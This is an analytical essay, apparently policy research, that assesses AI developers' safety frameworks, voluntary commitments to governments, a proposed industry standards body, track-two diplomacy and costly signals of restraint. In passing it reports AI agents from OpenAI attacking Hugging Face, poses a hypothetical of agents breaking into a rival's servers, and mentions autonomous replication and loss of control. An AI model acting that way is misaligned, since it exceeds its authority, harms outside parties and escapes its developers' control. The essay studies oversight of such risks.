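*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed study of how strong the companies' versions are. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. A phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The four groups of criteria in the table count equally towards the overall score.

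| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
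| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score is 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, which industries such as aviation had decades to reach. A more useful comparison is with a framework that combined AI companies' best existing provisions on every criterion, which would score 54 percent, three times the median.

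Companies copy little of each other's strongest provisions. Anthropic scores 75 percent for describing a senior executive responsible for risk, but no other company scores more than 25 percent, and the median is zero. Meta has the most detailed account of how its models might lead to a catastrophe, and most others have nothing comparable. Anthropic may have helped spread the idea of having a framework, but its rivals adopted much less of its framework's contents.

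Some provisions are weak at all twelve companies. None scores above 25 percent for stating how much risk it will accept, and companies often use words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. None commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and seven of the twelve say nothing about internal audits. These gaps make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken its own rules.

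The scores measure what each company promises in its document, so a company could score well by promising a test and then set the pass mark too low to catch anything. A company with good unpublished practices could also score badly. G42 came third, and SaferAI had helped write its framework, a possible conflict of interest that the study discloses. The study also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

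Publishing a framework has not become an internalised norm. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published one when SaferAI did its assessment: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. If the norm were firmly established, we would expect companies that ignored it to face visible consequences.

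### Do companies keep their promises?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework, but they have occasionally caught one failing to. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, which xAI removed from the final version. By then, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's limits for skill at cyberattacks.

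The best systematic evidence on compliance concerns an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded 15 companies to make in 2023. These included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checks them against evidence each company had made public by the end of 2024.

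Two researchers scored every company on every question, a total of 480 scores. They agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, and Apple came last with 13.

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no adequate evidence, so a low score could mean that it broke its promise or kept it without publishing the evidence. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, where companies have a good reason not to publish details. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores. With eleven zeros and a reported maximum of 66.7 percent,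 the average can't exceed 20.8 percent.

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 percent on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but the researchers generally gave credit to the half that had no models producing either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the promises were too vague to support a stricter test.

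A company can also keep a promise without changing its behaviour. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. To measure what the promises achieved, an evaluator would need to know how the same companies scored before they signed.

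Penalties may improve compliance. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. But the penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a court can check whether a company exceeded a precise published limit, while a promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break.

Courts may also enforce safety promises under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions before its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. The suit relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, according to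 Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

OpenAI had the second-highest score both for its framework and for how it treats risks. The incident shows that a company can have one of the better frameworks in the industry and still lose control of its systems. One incident can't show that frameworks are useless, since there might have been more without them.

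### Lessons from the chemical industry

No one has measured whether safety frameworks reduce harm, but researchers have studied similar rules in the chemical industry, which keeps better records. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies, worried about public anger and new laws, created a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in the late 1980s. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but the association had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

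In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants up to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industry rules without penalties attract companies that want the reputation without the effort.

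The members may also have had older plants that were harder to clean up. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study of the same period, they found that participation reduced accidents by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent.

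The two findings are compatible. When a plant explodes, its owner loses equipment and production, whereas pollution mostly harms people living nearby. Companies may therefore follow shared rules more closely when breaking them would hurt the companies themselves. If so, AI developers would comply better with rules against failures that embarrass them in front of customers than with rules meant to stop their models from helping attackers harm strangers. This is an inference from one industry, but an evaluator could test it by comparing developers' compliance with the two kinds of rule.

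All three studies cover years before the trade association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. Certification makes it harder for a member to ignore the codes unnoticed. But the certifiers check whether a company has a proper system for managing its risks and follows it. They do not set a limit on pollution, so a company with high emissions can still pass. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit against its own framework while doing little to reduce risk, if the framework demanded little.

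### The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI equivalent of the chemical industry's trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It has an information-sharing arrangement, runs a fund for independent safety research, and publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice.

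The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study of the White House commitments, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. This looks better than the chemical industry's record, where the worse polluters tended to join, but it is weak evidence that membership helps. The members are among the largest AI developers and have more staff to write and publish safety documents. Four of them founded the Forum in the same month they made their White House commitments, so the same motives may explain both.

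Felstead thinks such a body helps companies agree on general principles and share some information, but that they need to deal with each other directly to make binding commitments. Antitrust law is a larger obstacle to these commitments, because it forbids competitors from making certain agreements that harm customers. If three developers agree to delay their next models until all have passed a test, a court might see the delay as a safety measure or as an agreement to restrict supply. Felstead also identifies risks in agreements that fix prices, divide up markets or exchange commercially sensitive information. Until 2024, American companies could consult official guidelines that recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors.

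In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. He warned that the request might look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. His suspicion is reasonable, but the commission could permit joint testing without letting companies agree on prices or share plans for new products.

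### The proposed Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Amodei had called for similar coordination in an essay a few days earlier, but according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the three companies were already in talks by then, so an evaluator shouldn't credit the essay with starting them.

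The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese news report based on The Information's reporting, says the White House drafted an order to create one but stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new rules. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did more.

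They tentatively chose the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certifying independent auditors

The plan for the earlier promises answers one of the main criticisms by Wang and colleagues, who found the White House commitments too vague to assess consistently. The group had not decided whether the new body would test models itself. Such testing might duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

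The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is also a private organisation, but it has powers that the AI companies can't give themselves. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, a government agency supervises its rules, and it can fine firms or expel them from the business. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the new body's enforcement powers had not been set out. Without such powers, the body would be more like early Responsible Care than FINRA.

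Competitors worry that the three companies will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. 李 reports a similar concern that developers of open models, which anyone can download, would have little say in the standards. The first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many of those developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

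Even fair rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a developer with $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the same objection when he called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". Exempting companies with less capable models would remove much of the burden, and would be less risky than exempting every small company, because a small company's model can also be dangerous, especially if its weights are public.

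Cohere later signed a declaration with Anthropic, OpenAI and seven other AI companies that includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign. Cohere accepts the idea of common standards, so its objection is apparently to who controls them.

The three founders hoped to launch the Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. There was no public report of a launch by early December 2026. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state media report, relayed that all three had signed a voluntary White House accord committing them to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If the Authority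 opens, its membership list will be weak evidence of its value. A published finding that one of its founders had broken a rule, followed by a delay to that company's next release, would be better evidence.

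## What has a developer's diplomacy achieved?

A developer can publish research or adopt a safety framework by itself, but it needs others' agreement to slow down its rivals or get a law passed. Its diplomacy consists of its efforts to bring about joint restraint or shared rules through dealings with governments, international bodies and rivals. This includes a chief executive's speech at the United Nations or a private meeting between two rivals' safety teams, but not the sale of a chatbot to a ministry.

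Most of a developer's diplomacy never leads to a treaty, and companies can sign many of the resulting declarations without changing what they do. An evaluator therefore has to judge both talks that ended without an agreement and agreements that may have had no effect.

### Talks without a treaty

Diplomats call official negotiation between governments "track one". In "track two", people who can't make commitments for their governments, such as scientists, retired officials and company staff, discuss the same problems unofficially. They can explore ideas that a minister couldn't mention without seeming to concede something.

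Scholars of diplomacy don't expect such talks to produce treaties directly. In a 2007 RAND study of unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia, Dalia Dassa Kaye looked at whether the participants' thinking changed, whether their ideas spread at home, and whether officials eventually took them up. Lasting contacts between the participants matter too. Suppose engineers from two rival developers meet twice a year and never agree on anything. Then one company discovers that its AI agents have broken into the other's servers. Because they have met, its engineer phones her counterpart that evening instead of waiting a week for the lawyers.

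An evaluator can look for each of these effects. Interviews before the first meeting and a year later show whether people's beliefs changed, without relying on their memory of what they used to think. Phone and email records show who contacted whom after an incident. Drafts of official documents may show where an idea came from.

Diplomacy can take years to have a visible effect, so an early evaluation may find little to report. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders at first saw missile defences as harmless, while American scientists argued that defences would lead each side to build more missiles. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits such contacts with helping to change Soviet thinking before the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, 15 years after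 the conferences began.

AI has had similar meetings. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), from the British research institute Chatham House, describes one in Beijing in March 2024, where Western and Chinese scientists discussed "red lines" for AI. Chatham House thinks that such meetings can make the subject less political, but that their value depends on whether the findings reach policymakers. It also warns that scientists have their own political biases. Company staff have a conflict of interest as well, because their employers gain or lose from the rules under discussion.

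The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, organised talks close to track two diplomacy in late 2026. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions followed, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation published ten principles on 4 December. They include a statement that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication (AI systems copying themselves) and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). The scientists in Beijing had proposed similar limits, but so had many other people, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the idea passed from one group to the other.

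The G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 will be a better test. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement there, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. If the agreement includes these limits, and drafts show that the negotiators took them from the Dumfries House text, the talks will have influenced officials.

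Unofficial talks can also look more successful than they are. Organisers tend to invite people who are willing to compromise, so the participants may have agreed with each other before they arrived. Those who do change their minds may lose influence with their own side. For example, if an engineer returns from a meeting with a competitor and argues for a slower release, her colleagues may stop inviting her to planning meetings.

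### A ladder of evidence

Agreements leave more evidence than talks do, but some of it proves very little. The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, with examples from an imaginary campaign for safety testing.

| Evidence | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | A chief executive writes that developers should test models before release | Whether the company will do anything |
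| A signature | Five companies sign a promise to test | What counts as a test, and by when |
| A dated, checkable duty | Each company agrees to publish its results by 30 June | Whether it will |
| A verified act | An outside auditor confirms that one company ran the tests | Whether it would have run them anyway |
| A changed decision by someone else | A sixth company sees the results, runs the tests and cancels a release | Whether this reduced risk |

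The ladder ranks evidence rather than importance, and diplomacy can skip steps. An essay might persuade a rival to cancel a release without anyone signing anything. A pledge can also lead to action even if it sets no deadline. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that leading AI companies signed a pledge in 2024 to limit the risks of AI to elections, and that many published updates on their progress.

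### The promises of late 2026

Developers made an unusual number of joint promises in the last four months of 2026. The next table shows how far up the ladder each had moved by early December.

| Event | Who promised what | What outsiders can check | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Anthropic would admit outside evaluators | Who the evaluators are and what they publish | A changed decision at OpenAI, though its cause is uncertain |
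| UN Security Council briefing, 23 September | No specific promise | What the speakers said | A statement |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies promised internal controls and outside audits | Whether they hire auditors by 31 December | A dated duty |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Seven companies promised to disclose known risks and be able to interrupt their models | Whether test results appear in a public directory | A signature |
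| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | When the model comes out, but not when training was due to start | An act that the company itself reported |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | Participants from several companies helped to write ten principles | Very little | A statement |

The Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms, including Altman and Amodei, warned the Security Council about the risks of AI. The briefing could still matter if a government later cites it when changing its policy.

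The Dumfries House Principles are on the same level because they contain broad values and no deadlines. The Ditchley Foundation says they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and it names companies that took part but no signatories. Under one principle, developers and those who deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Without a rule for dividing the responsibility, no one could show that a company had violated this principle.

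The Paris declaration is slightly easier to check. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed it, and several governments supported it. Under the declaration, according to Libnanews (2026), evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. Anyone will be able to see whether the directory contains results. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, so a company with nothing in the directory can say it will add results later.

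The White House accord has the most specific duties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach. On 3 December the companies and President Trump's AI task force set deadlines. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how they will keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA (2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

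Because of this difference in wording, a company that has no auditor on 1 January has missed a deadline, whereas a company whose committee hasn't met by 1 February can say that it tried. Even the firm deadlines are easy to meet without achieving anything. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December and show it almost no documents, or set very low minimum standards and keep them private. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but probably no penalty.

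The duty to hire an auditor probably affects Anthropic and OpenAI least, since they had already promised to admit outside evaluators. Someone evaluating developers would learn more from whom Meta, Nvidia or xAI hires and what the auditor is allowed to see.

The December meeting also shows a risk of working closely with a government. Companies and officials together repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The assessment may be correct, but a developer that needs the White House's goodwill has a reason not to contradict it.

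### Did Amodei change OpenAI's mind?

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and could publish their conclusions without its editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

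Altman soon replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this matched Amodei's first step but didn't endorse his whole plan. If Amodei's essay caused OpenAI's promise, Anthropic's diplomacy changed a competitor's decision within days.

The timing and wording both support Anthropic's claim, since OpenAI is unlikely to have announced the same kind of access so soon afterwards by coincidence. But Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so the company already needed to reassure the public. The essay probably influenced what OpenAI promised and when,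 but the attack may have been a bigger reason for it to promise anything at all. If OpenAI would otherwise have made the same promise in December, Anthropic deserves credit for three months of earlier access.

OpenAI partly kept its promise with the embedded assessments it announced in November, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies have fallen short. He says the assessors aren't getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, because the companies also have intellectual property to protect. Anyone evaluating a developer should therefore check what the assessors could see, as well as whether the companies let them in.

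Mowshowitz describes in *AI #196* how OpenAI also tried diplomacy later in November, asking other developers to publish perplexity figures for their models as it had done. If a rival publishes comparable figures and says it did so at OpenAI's request, that will be evidence that the request changed the rival's decision, whereas OpenAI's own figures are not evidence that it influenced anyone.

Developers' promises have also influenced governments. In 2023 the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a code of conduct for AI developers that covered testing for biological threats and investing in cybersecurity. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI at the time, said the code was "built heavily upon" the voluntary commitments companies had made to the Biden administration. His account is strong evidence because he knew the negotiations, though he had a reason to emphasise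 his own side's influence. The developers share the credit with the officials who asked for the commitments. The code was voluntary too, so its effect on risk depends on whether developers followed it.

### What a promise costs

An evaluator can also judge a promise by what the company gives up to make it or would lose by breaking it. A costly signal is an action that someone insincere would be unlikely to take. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for governments to send one. They can give up resources immediately, for example by moving troops, or arrange to lose something later if they break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember.

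Suppose you think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Its chief executive writes an essay in favour of slowing down, which 90 percent of careful developers and 75 percent of careless ones would do. The probability that the developer is careful rises from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. If the developer instead delays its next model by six weeks, which 60 percent of careful developers and 10 percent of careless ones would do, the probability rises to about 86 percent. (These figures and those in the later examples are illustrative.)

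In their 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University applied this idea to AI companies. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. Toner's praise for Anthropic is more credible because she was on the board of OpenAI, a competitor, at the time and had little reason to offer it.

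Anthropic's second essay described a sacrifice of this kind. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes his announcement. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Google didn't wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

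The delay is better evidence than the September essay, but it is hard to confirm how much Anthropic gave up. Outsiders can't see its original schedule, so they can't tell a voluntary delay from one caused by a chip shortage. Anthropic may also regain some of what it gave up. It has confidentially filed draft documents for a stock market listing, and investors or new staff may value a reputation for caution. If a developer instead gives up a $200 million contract because the customer wants to remove a safeguard, the loss is easier to verify because the customer can confirm what happened.

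Anthropic has also adopted a smaller restriction, which now bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. This gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. A critic could reasonably ask why Anthropic waits only 14 days if it thinks 60 are necessary. The likely reason is that a law would also bind its competitors.

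### Why developers make conditional promises

If a developer promises to slow down if its rivals do, it gives up nothing when they refuse. The promise is therefore weak evidence of the developer's intentions, but it can still be sensible. As a simple example, the table shows one developer's gain or loss, in arbitrary units, when it and a rival each decide whether to slow down or race.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
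|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 5 | −4 |
| Developer races | 3 | 0 |

The developer does best by doing what its rival does. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 5p − 4(1 − p) = 9p − 4 on average, and racing is worth 3p, so slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds. A developer that is only 50 percent confident in its rival will race, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Anything that raises its confidence above two-thirds changes the decision. A report from evaluators inside the rival's offices could do this, which is the best argument for starting with evaluators.

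But if racing against a slower rival is worth 7 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. Each developer could promise to slow down if the other did, but each would have a reason to break the promise. More information wouldn't change that. The developers would need a penalty for breaking the promise, such as a fine. The value of a conditional promise therefore depends partly on how much a developer could gain by breaking it, which neither developer is likely to reveal.

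Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He also says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long they can wait alone. Some kinds of coordination would also need government support because of antitrust law.

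In September, Infobae criticized Anthropic for agreeing only to let others watch it, while any slowdown always depended on someone else. The November delay partly answers this, since Anthropic announced it without waiting for a competitor to do the same. But the delay was six weeks, much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

### Do companies lobby for what they ask for?

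An evaluator can test a developer's consistency more easily than its sincerity. If a developer publicly asks for regulation, the evaluator can check what it did when legislators proposed some. The Future of Life Institute includes companies' policy engagement in the evidence for its index, and state bills provide the clearest cases.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments that would limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he wasn't certain. The governor vetoed the bill.

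OpenAI argued that the federal government, rather than individual states, should regulate the most powerful models. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he suggested that a federal agency license them. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company can reasonably oppose a bad bill while supporting regulation in general. If it also opposes the alternative it once proposed, an evaluator should give its general support little weight.

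Later bills required less of developers and met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, three weeks before the governor signed it. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted similar federal or European obligations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act as too broad, but Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for the version that became law. Their support is weaker evidence than it looks, because these laws mostly require large developers to publish the kind of document that the two companies already had.

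A company can obey a law without supporting its purpose. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a company will write one document for the law and another that it actually means. The explanation may be harmless, since a company has good reason to keep legally enforceable promises precise and narrow. Even then, an official who relied on the legal document would know less about the company's real plans.

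Developers and their leaders have also spent money on opposing sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in 2025 with over $100 million, opposes strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the group's main donors. He gave the money personally, so it shows what one of OpenAI's leaders wants but doesn't prove the company's position. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic's spending matches its public message better, but it could also help the company win rules that suit it.

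Lobbying can undo more than a declaration achieves. France proposed in 2022 that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose such rules. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister in Macron's government, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus suggests that support for Mistral explains much of France's change of position, though he can't show how much. The EU kept some rules for these models anyway. An evaluator who credits Mistral for signing the Paris declaration in 2026 should also consider what it argued for in 2023.

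### Self-interest and the case against coordination

The timing of Anthropic's essays made some people suspicious. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readings of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before the company sells shares to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, criticized the November essay, arguing that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep others out. He added that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could shut it down.

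Le Pogam's first argument is weaker against the waiting period than it might be against expensive certification, because small companies that don't train frontier models wouldn't have to wait. But the waiting period could still favour whoever is ahead. Suppose Anthropic is six weeks ahead of an American rival, and a law makes both wait 75 days before using a new model for research. Anthropic would still be six weeks ahead, but a Chinese developer that the law doesn't reach could gain up to 75 days on both of them. This difference between domestic and foreign competitors fits Amodei's support for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

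His second argument is harder to answer. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts and state governments would then share some of the power. But neither would necessarily stop a federal agency from extending a waiting period to punish a company that the president disliked.

Other critics think companies shouldn't be deciding these questions at all. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an international association for safe AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies can't keep making the decisions alone. Mowshowitz shares the worry that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it, and adds that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

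In September Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that a joint slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. He had also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. The argument against a joint slowdown is that a company can delay a dangerous model without asking its competitors, and that an agreement between competitors may protect them more than the public. But as in the chemical industry, a company may have less reason to be careful when the harm falls mostly on strangers.

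Governments have objected as well. Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. A developer can't overcome either objection by improving its own conduct. So far, Anthropic's clearest diplomatic successes have been with companies that already shared some of its concerns. But Meta signed the White House accord, so it seems willing to accept controls that each company applies to itself, if not limits that competitors set together.

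## Do these contributions last?

Developers can withdraw much of what they contribute to safety. To find out how much would be left, an evaluator can ask what would happen if the developer lost interest, ran short of money, or lost the people who did the work.

How long a contribution lasts depends on what kind it is. A published paper lasts, but it becomes less useful as models change. A software test also lasts, but someone has to update it for each new generation of models. A norm is more fragile, because rivals who took a precaution only to match the developer may drop it when the developer does. Diplomacy leaves a signed text, but the trust between negotiators can disappear when one of them changes jobs.

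### What keeps a benefit going

An open licence gives everyone permission to use, change and share a piece of work. The developer can stop issuing new versions, but normally can't withdraw permission for those already released. If Anthropic abandoned its auditing tool Petri, the UK's AI Security Institute could keep using and improving its copy, as long as it still had access to AI models to serve as the auditor and the judge.

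A tool, such as a safety test, is also more likely to last if several organisations maintain it independently. Suppose each maintainer has a 20 percent chance of dropping a test in any year. (The figures in this and later worked examples are illustrative.) With one maintainer, the test has about a 33 percent chance of surviving five years. With three, any of whom could continue alone, the chance is about 70 percent. But if the three are instead following a norm that collapses when any one of them leaves, and each is equally likely to leave, the norm has only about a 4 percent chance of lasting five years. Adding participants can therefore make a norm less likely to last, unless something discourages them from leaving.

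A neutral host, such as the nonprofit that took over Petri, protects a tool if its original developer changes its mind. But if most of the host's budget came from Anthropic, Anthropic's budget cuts could still threaten the tool even though Anthropic could no longer edit it. A neutral host therefore works best with outside funding.

A contribution usually has the strongest support when it is adopted into law, because a company can't repeal a law by itself. Governments can still repeal laws or challenge them, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Laws are also slow to change, so a law might still require a particular test after models have learned to recognise it.

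### The promise to pause

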